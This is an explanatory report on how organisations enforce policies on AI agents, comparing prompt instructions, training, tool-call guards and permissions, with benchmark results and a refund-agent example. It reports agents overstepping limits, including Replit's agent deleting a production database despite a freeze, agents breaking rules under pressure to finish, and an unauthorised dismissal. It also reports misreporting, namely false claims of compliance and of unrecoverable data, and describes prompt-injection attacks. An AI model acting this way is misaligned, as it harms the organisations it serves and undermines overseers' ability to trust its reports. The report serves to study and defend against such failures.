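# Holding AI agents to an organisation's policies and measuring their calibration

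## What do policy, reliability and calibration mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools and reading what they return. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and carry out back-office procedures. Because an agent can change a database or send a payment, its mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer usually does. An organisation that lets an agent act on its systems therefore wants the agent to follow the organisation's policy, meaning its rules for how to do the work and what it allows. It also wants a warning when the agent is likely to fail.

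IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for digital industries, notes that there is no consensus on the definition of "agent". It describes agents by their common features, which are the ability to plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. It also makes a more useful distinction between an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) and its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). A company can narrow an agent's action-space while giving it more autonomy, and much of the case for giving agents more work depends on this.

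### How a tool call reaches a real system

A language model on its own only produces output for other software to use. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes how that output leads to action in five steps. The developer's application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run one of those tools with specific argument values. The application runs the code. It then sends the result back to the model. The model replies with a final answer or another tool call. One of the guide's examples is a tool that issues a refund for a lost order. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt at a task.

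So the model's request always passes through at least one ordinary program, and often two, run by the company or a supplier it chose, before any money moves. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, the application passes each call to a separate server that holds the tool, and the standard requires that server to validate the inputs and control access. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, bases the case for its own product on this arrangement in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. The model can reach the outside world only through the software that runs its tool calls, so AWS would put the controls there.

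### A refund agent and its three rules

An online shop might use an agent to answer customers. The agent may refund up to $50, but it must verify the customer's identity before any refund. It must also pass disputed cases to staff, which is called escalation.

Real policies are longer than the shop's three rules. In *τ-bench* (2024), a test that simulates customer-service work, the retail agent has to authenticate customers even when they supply their user ID, obtain an explicit "yes" before it changes an order, and transfer the customer to a person if and only if the request falls outside what it can do. The refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) has eight rules, one of which is to refund exactly the amount that an eligibility check authorised. But even the shop's three rules differ in how much information is needed to check them, which matters a good deal for enforcement.

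The $50 cap is a fixed limit, so a program can check it by comparing one number in the tool call with 50, without using anything else from the conversation. But someone has to write the comparison correctly. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the manual for the language in which AWS customers write such checks, gives an example that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code that follows permits only amounts below 500. It would block a refund of exactly $500, which is a small case of over-blocking, meaning refusing or holding up an action that the policy allows. The opposite mistake is also easy to make. If the shop's cap applies to each refund, an agent can return $180 in four payments of $45 without exceeding it.

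A rule that an agent must verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund is a procedure. The refund call looks the same whether or not the agent verified the customer, so a check has to use a trustworthy record of what happened earlier. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, counts only tool results and the user's own messages as facts, never the model's claims. Otherwise an agent could satisfy the rule by asserting that it had verified someone. An agent can also violate a procedure by leaving out a step. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) separates these omissions from forbidden actions, such as granting a change to an ineligible customer, and points out that checking one action at a time does not guide an agent through the rest of the procedure. For example, blocking a refund stops the payment but doesn't get the customer's identity verified.

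Whether a charge is disputed is a matter of judgement. A customer who writes that the parcel held the wrong item may be disputing the charge or just reporting a mix-up, and two experienced members of staff could classify the message differently. *SCOPE* (2026), which breaks policies into small questions for a model to answer, uses escalation to illustrate the difficulty. The agent's last reply is enough to show whether it handed the customer to a person, but judging whether the handover was warranted requires the full conversation. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) makes the broader point that real workflows depend on the dialogue rather than on any single value in a tool call.

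Sometimes the conversation doesn't contain the facts the agent needs either. The customer may already have asked their bank to reverse the payment, and the only record of that may be in a finance system that the agent has no tool to read. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate class of failure, in which the right judgement depends on facts about the organisation that never reach the model. A shop can handle part of the problem with a fixed check, such as treating every order with an open bank reversal as disputed, but the check misses disputes that nobody has recorded.

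### Where a rule can act

The simplest place to put a rule is in the agent's instructions, either in the text that the model reads before the conversation starts or in the descriptions of its tools. Instructions can hold all three of the shop's rules, including the one about disputes, but they don't force the agent to comply. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a set-up in which the agent has access to the policy through its support role, but no software enforces the order of remedies in that policy, so compliance still depends on the model. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

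Developers can also build rules into a model by training it to refuse some requests and to follow legitimate instructions. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow a term from the study of human organisations, the "zone of indifference", for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. In current AI systems, they write, safety training and system instructions set the limits of that zone. Training is a poor way to set the shop's $50 cap, because the shop probably does not train the model and may want a different cap next month.

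A company can install a guard at the tool call, which is a check outside the model that allows or blocks the call before it runs. Such guards are now sold commercially. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one in March 2026. It intercepts traffic between the agent and its tools, and a compliance team can change its rules without touching the agent's code. Guards are useful because they apply the same rules even when the model has been misled. For example, in one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer's support ticket contains a comment claiming that a member of staff already agreed to a full refund. Even if the model acts on the comment, a $50 cap at the tool call would block any larger refund.

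But a guard of this kind covers only tool calls. In another task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and one wrong response is to promise it. An agent that does this makes no refund call, so the guard has nothing to block and the customer receives a written promise.

Finally, an organisation can apply a policy by requiring a person's approval. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. IMDA describes a range of arrangements, in which a person approves every action, approves only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or merely observes and may audit the work afterwards. People can apply the rule about disputes in a way that a numerical check cannot, but they are slow. AWS also warns of approval fatigue, and IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency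 to accept whatever a machine proposes. The approval step itself must also be enforced. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without getting the user confirmation it was supposed to get.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that intervenes at five points in an agent's work. Two of the interventions give the model text, one through its standing instructions and the other through its tool descriptions. A filter stops forbidden requests before the model starts planning, an approval step pauses risky actions until a person confirms them, and a formatter shapes the final answer. None involves retraining the model.

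The shop could sensibly start by putting the cap in a guard and the identity rule in a guard that keeps a record of the conversation, and leaving disputes to instructions backed by staff. AWS would go further and treat the model as untrusted, arguing that planted text or the model's own errors can defeat both prompts and training. AWS sells the alternative, so its advice warrants some skepticism, but that doesn't weaken its point about planted text.

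### Compliance, reliability, calibration and delegation

An agent complies when none of its actions breaks the policy or exceeds a limit the organisation has set. An action that does either is a violation, even if the task succeeds and no one is visibly harmed.

Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent behaves, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Rabanser and colleagues took this four-way division from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable refund agent handles the same case the same way each time and copes when the customer words the request differently. When it fails, its stated confidence gives some warning and the damage is small.

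Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its observed success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the attempts to which it gives 80% confidence will succeed. Discrimination is a related measure of how well the agent's confidence separates the attempts that succeed from those that fail.

Delegation here means letting an agent complete a task without a person reviewing each action or result. Tomašev and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a transfer of authority and responsibility that also settles who answers for the outcome. They use "trust calibration" to mean that people's trust in an agent matches what it can do. An agent's confidence figures can be accurate even when its managers trust it far too much or too little, for instance because they never look at the figures.

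An agent can easily have one of these properties without another. A refund agent that escalates every case to staff will never exceed the cap, pay an unverified customer or mishandle a dispute, but it also resolves nothing. Another agent can skip the identity check and still send the right $30 to the right person. The customer is happy and the order record is correct, but the agent has violated a policy and could have sent the money to a stranger. *NOMOS* describes this pattern, in which the agent completes the visible task but silently breaks the policy, as characteristic of agents whose rules exist only in the prompt.

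An agent can also be bad at its job but good at predicting where it will go wrong. For example, an agent handling 100 refund cases might state 90% confidence on 60 of them and get 54 right, then state 20% on the other 40 and get 8 right. It fails 38 times, which is poor, but if staff take over the 40 doubtful cases, only six of its failures remain. A second agent might also get 62 cases right but state 62% confidence on every case. It would be just as well calibrated by this measure, but staff couldn't use its confidence to decide which cases to take over.

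All such figures depend on what counts as "success". If the shop counts a case as a success whenever the right customer gets the right amount, then the agent that skipped the identity check was right to be confident. The shop can learn about compliance from the agent's confidence only if its definition of success includes compliance.

### The claim and its parts

Together, these ideas suggest that it is reasonable to give agents more work when enforced limits restrict the harm they can do and calibration shows when to trust them.

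Versions of this are common. AWS writes of a "safety envelope" inside which an agent can operate freely, and IMDA expects organisations to adopt agents with greater confidence if they manage the risks properly. The appeal lies in how the two halves cover for each other. A cap still holds on the day the agent is confident and wrong, while a low confidence score might catch the $40 refund to the wrong customer that the cap lets through. The argument bundles together several propositions, however, and they could be true or false separately:

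1. Software can enforce the rules that matter, without blocking so much legitimate work that the agent is no longer worth running. This is easiest to believe of the $50 cap and hardest to believe of the rule about disputes.
2. Enforcement bounds the harm. A cap on each refund does not cap the total: if the shop's agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and pays at most one refund in each, the worst day costs $100,000. Nor does it limit harms of another kind, such as reading a customer's address out to a stranger.
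3. The agent's confidence is accurate on the organisation's own cases, separates good attempts from bad ones, and arrives early enough for someone to step in. A low score after the refund has gone out is of little use.
4. The organisation can act on that confidence, which requires staff who have time for the cases they receive and who handle them better than the agent would.
5. Limits and calibration together leave a residual risk that is worth accepting for the work the agent saves. The answer will vary by task. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter authority over irreversible actions, such as sending an external email, than over reversible ones, such as drafting it.
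6. Organisations that have both assurances do in fact delegate more. This is a prediction about behaviour, and it could fail even if all the rest held.

The first four propositions are not enough to establish the fifth, because limits and confidence scores may fail on the same cases. In the example of the dispute recorded only in the finance system, the guard allows the call because the refund is for $45 and the customer has passed the identity check. The agent's confidence is also high because it has no sign of trouble. Rabanser and colleagues warn that organisations could use good reliability scores to justify premature deployment if they treat the scores as sufficient when they are only necessary. They note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable with nobody checking its work.

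## How well do agents follow rules they are only told?

An organisation that relies on instructions to govern its agent writes its policy into the system prompt, the text placed before the conversation. The model receives the policy, the customer's messages and whatever its tools return as one stretch of text, with markers showing where each part came from. Any extra weight it gives the organisation's rules over the customer's messages comes from training.

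### Training a model to keep to a policy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text that a tool returns. They generated examples in which a lower-ranked message contradicts a higher-ranked one, and trained the model to answer as if the lower one weren't there. When the two were compatible, the model learned to follow both. This should help when a customer tells the refund agent to ignore its $50 limit. It may help less with a policy that the agent has to look up, because a handbook opened with a file tool counts as tool output, which ranks lowest.

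Another kind tunes a model on a particular organisation's policy. Gao, Shen and colleagues did this at ByteDance (*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, 2025). They extracted the reasoning behind replies by highly rated service staff and trained models to imitate it. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model drafts replies, a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. For each case, a model turned the service policy into a checklist of desired and undesired behaviours, each with its own weight in the score.

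Reinforcement learning against the checklist improved policy compliance far more than imitating good staff did. On a five-point scale, the strongest base model went from 3.33 to 3.43 after imitation, then to 4.15 after the first round of reinforcement learning. It finished at 4.19, compared with 3.62 for an untuned GPT-5.2. The share of replies with a serious business risk, such as overpromising or admitting the platform's liability, fell from 31.1% to 8.7%. In live trials, the tuned system resolved more issues than the production model and passed fewer customers to staff.

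The compliance score calls for some caution because the same proprietary model was both the judge and the base for the best version. On 200 sampled cases, though, the judge's compliance scores closely tracked those of human experts. But a company can't tell from an average grade of 4.19 how often the agent breaks a rule.

### How τ-bench tests rule-following

τ-bench, the customer-service test from 2024, was built to find out whether an agent does the right thing under a written policy. A language model plays the customer, working from a persona and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent has the policy in its system prompt and tools that read and change a mock database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that a correct run would have left.

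In the original 2024 results, which are now out of date, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. In the retail part, its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task was below 25%.

The successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom domain in which the customer must carry out some of the steps. According to Kang and colleagues, each task requires the agent either to make a correct change or to refuse, and the grader checks both the database and statements about the conversation. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report for an open model, uses a corrected version of the airline tasks because some answers in the original answer key were wrong. Small score differences between models on the uncorrected tasks therefore mean little.

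### What a correct final state hides

The refund agent that skipped the identity check but paid the right customer would pass a test that compares only final states. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, which found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data were hidden violations of this kind, even though the final state was correct.

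Unlike a benchmark, a live company has no answer key to check an agent's actions against. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that some τ²-bench tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. An agent can cancel a non-refundable booking and leave the customer satisfied, with no sign of a problem in the transcript. On the airline tasks the paper studied, 78% of failures silently left the database wrong.

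Companies often ask another model to grade the transcript. Im tested this approach on 2,160 τ²-bench conversations. The judge model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded a conversation twice, but it agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2% of the conversations. Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change, and the judge passed at least ten of them, even when it had the policy document. A stronger judge passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

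Agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of Im's conversations that had no added safeguards. The rate was 19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the retailer. Part of that gap may reflect how many tasks in each domain call for a refusal, but the gap is still a good reason not to assume that a compliance rate measured under one policy will hold under another.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) grades both the result and the procedure. The benchmark was built at Salesforce, is dated October 2026, and has 555 tasks in nine areas of business. Each task has its own checks on which tools the agent must call, with what arguments and in what order, what the reply must convey, how the records must look at the end, and what must not happen. The agent passes a task only if every check holds. A forbidden call counts against it even when the tool refuses the request.

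Tests need to check both the agent's reply and calls and the resulting customer data. In one run, the agent charged a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply and the order of its calls passed, and the error showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

The sixteen systems tested passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first and Claude Opus 5 second, with the top eight within three points of each other. For the four systems that Banerjee and colleagues checked for this effect, grading only the reply would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11 points. τ-bench's database comparison would probably miss less, but these figures don't measure that. Customer support was by far the hardest area, with an average pass rate of 56.4%.

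On the 165 tasks that prohibit something, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of 2,640 trials and broke at least one in the other 232. Agents may break prohibitions more often in other settings, because the benchmark's standard set-up shows the model only the tools for one part of the job at a time, so a forbidden tool was sometimes unavailable. Agents passed the whole task in only 66.8% of these trials, compared with 82.1% on tasks without prohibitions. In most of the failed trials, the agent broke no prohibition but didn't do the permitted work properly.

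### Misread rules and long documents

Agents break some rules by mistake. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, tasks in a business system that handles orders, stock and staff. Sonnet scored above 80% on the easy tasks. As the number of constraints grew, the agents began to miss some of them. One agent, told to order only from American vendors, identified them by words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the system recorded each vendor's country. Another split up an employee's holiday when the policy required consecutive days. In purchasing tasks, the agents looked up the required profit margin correctly and then left it out of the plan. The study used 20 scenarios and older models, so it is better evidence of how agents miss rules than of how often they do.

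Real policies also run much longer than the few pages in τ-bench. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Surge AI, placed agents in mock companies with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. It altered the handbook for every task, so a model could not rely on a policy it had seen before. In July 2026 the best configuration, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of trials. The best GPT-5.6 Sol configuration passed 23.5%, and most leading systems scored lower.

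The grading partly explains why these numbers are so low. A task has about 13 criteria on average, and missing one fails the trial. If an agent met each criterion independently 92% of the time, it would pass about 35% of trials. Forgiving a single miss roughly doubles the leaders' scores. Panavas and colleagues object to forgiving it because the missed criterion is often an approval or a hold. Their objection is fair, since a company that tolerates one missed approval per job is barely enforcing its policy.

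The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of length, because its agents also face cluttered inboxes, stale files and conflicting messages. The failed runs are more informative than the score. In one, a medical-billing rule set a hard stop for lab results older than six months. The result on file was a day too old, and its date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash asked the insurer to authorise the treatment anyway, without opening the file. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 identified a $7,500 item that the employee responsible might have approved himself. It looked up five people to establish who he was and retrieved every fact it needed, but then confused him with the finance controller in its reasoning and cleared the item.

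### Pressure from people

Recent models follow a rule stated only in the prompt better than might be expected when a customer argues against it. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as a support agent that may change an account's email address only when a system message confirms the user's identity. Simulated users claimed authority, said that others agreed, cited sources or simply repeated the demand. Five of the models, including two versions of GPT-6, never changed the address in 960 conversations each in which the user lacked valid verification, and they still served at least 98% of verified users.

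The smallest model, Ministral 3B, gave way in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those followed a claim of authority. No model violated a rule in response to repetition alone. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the five firm models, abandoned correct answers to factual questions in at least 96% of conversations when a user pushed back. A model that gives way in an argument may therefore still follow a rule about actions.

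This was about the easiest kind of rule to keep, because the policy was short and a line from the system stated whether the condition held. For six of the seven models, the results also leave out scenarios that the model got wrong without any pressure. A persistent customer would have more to argue about with a rule like the shop's, that staff must handle disputed charges.

Agents seem to be affected more by pressure from inside the organisation than from outside it. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) put agents in the position of auditors judging an estimate. Pressure from the client did not make the GPT-6 models, Opus or Sonnet more lenient in any trial. An unsupported challenge from the agent's superior changed the judgement in every configuration, though it pushed the GPT-6 models and Opus towards caution. In a human-resources task from *HANDBOOK.md*, only two named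 people could authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president who was not one of them ordered it. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one, it searched for the required authorisation, noted that there was none and went ahead.

### When the goal conflicts with the rule

A task can give an agent a reason to break a rule even when nobody is pressuring it to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) set a performance target that conflicted with a rule, to study agents that understand the rule and break it to improve their results.

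*EAIR* (2026) tested several agents working together under a shared spending cap of $40 for the quarter. Each agent could approve payments of up to $20 alone. Through individually permitted payments, they broke the cap in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure to hit service targets, and in 26 of 30 under strong pressure. Thirty runs at each level are too few to be confident that the extra pressure caused the rise. It is more worrying that the agents usually overspent even under mild pressure, since they had access to the shared limit.

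*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) was a larger and cleaner experiment. In each of its 97 scenarios, the only way to finish the job is to break a rule that the user has no authority to lift. For example, a payment might need a second signature when the signer is away. An agent that complies does most of the work, then stops and reports back. Lee and colleagues put the same rule either in the user's request or in an internal document that the task pointed to. They also ran each version with and without a push to finish. The push consisted of standing instructions to complete the task, a sentence in the request and up to six automated reminders.

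| Where the agent finds the rule | Violations without the push | Violations with the push |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These figures are averages over 12 open models. The push raised violations in both rows. Half of the added violations came before any reminder, so even an ordinary instruction to finish the work has an effect. Companies routinely put such instructions in agents' prompts because agents tend to stop early without them.

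Where the rule appeared affected compliance more than the push did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a preference for rules that arrive as instructions, which is roughly what one would expect from models trained to rank instructions above tool results. Forgetting explains little of the difference. When the push was present, 98.3% of the document-rule violations came after a tool had displayed the rule, and in 87 of the 98 that a judge model examined, the agent had written the rule down before acting. One agent noted that an emergency route was only for payments the bank had returned, then used it to pay out a research grant that lacked a signature.

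With the push, gpt-oss-120b broke the document's rule in 89.7% of tasks and GLM 5.3 in 1.0%. Every scenario forces a conflict, so these are not rates for ordinary work, and the experiment included no proprietary models. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that an agent will follow a rule if it has clearly understood it.

The agents' own reports are little help in finding the violations. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance for 12 of the 20 violations the judge examined. Panavas and colleagues found that in nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken.

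### Replit's agent and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. By his account, he had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent nevertheless deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him wrongly that he couldn't restore it. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the technical permissions to break it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, so that protecting production data would no longer depend on the agent following an instruction.

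Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, meaning the actions and systems it had permission to use. Staying within scope is a broader requirement than following a refund policy, and this single report gives no failure rate to compare with the benchmarks. It suggests that a developer's newest model is not necessarily its most obedient, and that OpenAI considered the fault serious enough to hold back the release.

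### The case for instructions

Written instructions are still useful. They are easy to write and change, and where a rule appears affects how often agents break it. In *Unfinished-Bench*, moving a rule from a document into the request cut violations from 32.2% to 4.7% without the push. A company could quickly do this for the few rules it cares about most, though not for all 124 pages of a handbook.

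Instructions also cover rules that need judgement. One task in *HANDBOOK.md* asks the agent to schedule exit interviews under a written procedure, but the procedure's author has since amended it by email, and departing employees have replied with their own constraints. An agent that reads the emails can book the right meetings, while a program that enforced the written procedure exactly would not. The shop's rule about disputed charges also needs judgement.

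Newer models seem to be getting better at following rules they are only told, though GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception. When Surge AI released *HANDBOOK.md* in June 2026, no model passed more than 25% of trials. Within weeks, Claude Fable 5 had passed 36.2%. In *Unfinished-Bench*, half of the open models broke document rules in at most 6.2% of tasks when nothing pushed them to finish.

Volume is still a problem, because an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of the shop's 2,000 daily conversations commits 20 violations a day. The shop can tolerate that many late replies or clumsily worded messages, but probably not that many payments to people whose identity nobody has checked. Panavas and colleagues, whose benchmark is entirely about instructions, recommend enforcing hard controls outside the model.

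## How can software stop an action that breaks a rule?

A company can enforce a rule outside the model in two main ways. It can deny the agent permission, so that the system receiving the request refuses it, or it can install a guard that inspects each tool call before it reaches that system. Companies already use permissions to control their staff.

### Permissions

A credential is the password or digital key that identifies one program to another. If the shop's refund agent uses a staff member's credential, it can do anything that person can do. The shop should give the agent its own credential, which might allow it to read orders and request refunds but not to delete records. If the agent then tries to delete the order database, the database will reject the command, whether the agent misread an instruction or a customer tricked it.

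The shop can also withhold tools. An agent with no email tool can't email one customer's address to another customer. The shop can also put the $50 cap in the payment service instead of the agent's software, so that it applies to every program that requests a refund, including agents that other teams add later.

Permissions can also depend on the agent's role. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests Skilder, a product that groups tools into roles such as first-line support or billing. The company decides at the start of a session which roles the agent may take. The agent loads a role when it needs one, and Skilder's server runs a tool call only if the tool belongs to a role the agent has loaded. A support agent can therefore load a fraud role halfway through a conversation if the company permits it, but it can't load an administrator role that the company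 hasn't permitted.

In one test, a user got ordinary help and then claimed that a manager had verbally approved deleting some accounts. Agents that could see every tool carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 attempts, while agents in a Skilder session that permitted only the support role never did. The researchers work for the company that sells Skilder, and they tested a simulation of its authorisation layer, not the live product. They also report that a team of specialist agents did just as well once the administrator agent was removed, so the protection came from taking the tools away.

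Restricting an agent's permissions prevents many attacks but also blocks legitimate work. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) let agents read a customer's records but not change anything. The success rate of attacks that put malicious instructions directly in the agent's prompt fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom was the exception to this drop in completed tasks, because its ordinary tasks required no changes.

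The refund agent has to pay people, so it can't do its job with a read-only credential. A permission can control whether the agent issues refunds at all, but a separate check has to distinguish proper refunds from improper ones.

### Code or a second model

The simplest guard is fixed code. In the system that Sankar and colleagues built, the code allows a call only if all of the following are true:

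- at least one rule permits this kind of action;
- the call meets every requirement that applies to it;
- no prohibition applies;
- none of the checks ended in an error.

The software therefore refuses actions by default. For the shop, the permit might allow support agents to refund an order belonging to the customer in the conversation, and the requirement might limit the refund to $50.

Alternatively, a second language model can read the policy, the conversation and the proposed call, and judge whether the call complies. This model can handle questions that are hard to write as code, such as whether a customer is disputing a charge, but it is slower than a fixed check, which takes microseconds. When *NOMOS* included a rebuilt version of PolicyGuard, the model-based verifier by Kang and colleagues, simulated conversations took 74% longer on average.

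A judge also makes mistakes, and models differ in whether they miss more violations or raise more false alarms. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), a small model trained as a guard blocked 72% of the violating actions that a web agent proposed. On a separate test set, 90.3% of the guard's errors were missed violations. The guard model in *StepGuard* (2026) made 307 false alarms and 268 misses, and the false alarms came mostly from excessive caution. A company that buys a judge should find out which mistake it makes more often.

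### How ToolGuard turns a policy into code

Few companies want to write fixed code by hand to enforce a long handbook. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system called ToolGuard that uses language models to write the checks in advance. Its example is an airline's cancellation policy. A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, customers with economy or basic economy tickets may cancel only if they bought travel insurance. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation before cancelling.

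ToolGuard handles this policy in six steps:

1. A language model splits the document into separate rules and records the passage behind each one. The cancellation policy yields three: the 24-hour and airline-cancellation rule, the insurance rule and the confirmation rule.
2. The model attaches each rule to the tools it governs. All three belong to the tool that cancels a reservation. The model sets aside any rule that a check could not verify from the information available before the call.
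3. The model writes examples that comply with each rule and examples that violate it. A compliant one is a passenger with an insured basic economy ticket who meets the insurance conditions. A violating one might be a passenger with an uninsured economy ticket who booked three days ago. A person can review the rules and examples at this point.
4. A model turns the examples into automated tests, with invented replies from the airline's database, and writes the check. It keeps rewriting the code until every test passes or it runs out of attempts.
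5. When the agent tries to cancel a reservation, the check runs first. It can read the values in the call and the conversation so far, and it can look up the booking.
6. If the call breaks a rule, the agent gets an explanation in place of a cancellation. It can then correct the call or tell the customer why it can't proceed.

Zwerdling and colleagues tested ToolGuard on 22 airline tasks from τ-bench in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. They ran each task ten times. Without a guard, the agent succeeded on 45% of attempts (a pass^1 of 0.450) and got 5 of the 22 tasks right all ten times (a pass^10 of 0.227). With ToolGuard, it succeeded on 68.5% of attempts (a pass^1 of 0.685) and got 11 tasks right all ten times (a pass^10 of 0.500). Showing the agent the policy again before every action helped much less, raising the number of tasks it got right all ten times from 5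 to 6 (a pass^10 of 0.273).

This is a large improvement, but the choice of tasks favours a guard. Every request in the test broke a rule, so the results provide little evidence of how often ToolGuard would block a valid request. ToolGuard also can't help when the agent wrongly refuses a cancellation that the policy allows, because the agent then makes no call for ToolGuard to check.

### Errors in the translation

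The quality of the checks depends on how well the models interpret the policy. Three of the researchers mapped policy passages to each tool by hand and compared the result with the models' mappings. The best mapping, by GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of the selected passages that were relevant (0.88), with recall, the share of the relevant passages that the model found (0.77). The low recall matters more, because a reviewer can delete an irrelevant passage much more easily than notice a missing one. When the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document, F1 fell to between 0.65 and 0.73, which suggests that the models may do worse on long handbooks.

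Zwerdling and colleagues then wrote 61 tests of their own for the finished checks. The checks that GPT-4.1 built from the hand-made mapping passed 82% of these tests on average, and those built from the automatic mapping passed 75%. The failed checks refused permitted actions more often than they allowed violations, which they attribute to code that crashed before it finished. ToolGuard treats a crash as a refusal, so a broken check can pass every test for violations by accident.

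These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones presumably write better code. But in *NOMOS*, from October 2026, the compiler still had to repair or reject 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules that a current open model extracted from policies. One model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no customer could ever have authenticated. A much larger model still proposed six rules, out of 91, that depended on a value the tool doesn't take.

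Ordinary software caught these faults by comparing each rule with the descriptions of the tools. After the repairs, the share of data-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the airline's confirmation rule, and a looser reading gives 36.8%. The counts also cover only the clauses that the study's own reference rules encode. Even so, the repairs reduced violations much more than prompts or reminders have.

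### VeriGuard and Decision Gate

Google's *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical proof. A language model writes both the code for the check and a list of formal conditions the code must satisfy. A separate program then tries to prove that whenever the starting conditions hold, running the code produces a result that meets the final conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises the code.

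VeriGuard and a judge model given the same information both cut the success rate of attacks to zero with all four agent models. But agents completed more tasks under VeriGuard than under the judge: 63.3% against 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 85.1% against 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The proof may have contributed little, because attack success had already reached zero before Miculicich and colleagues added the verification step. When VeriGuard only blocked the offending action, Gemini completed 38.1% of its tasks, slightly fewer than under the judge. It completed 63.3% when VeriGuard withheld only the suspicious tool call, told the agent which policy it had violated and asked for a new plan. When VeriGuard gave the explanation but didn't block the call, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. So the guard should both stop the call and give the reason, as ToolGuard does.

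Another IBM system, the Decision Gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026), combines code with a judge, a decision model that returns probabilities instead of text. The code checks facts in the records, such as dates and amounts. The judge answers yes/no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation. The gate counts an answer as "no" only if the judge gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.

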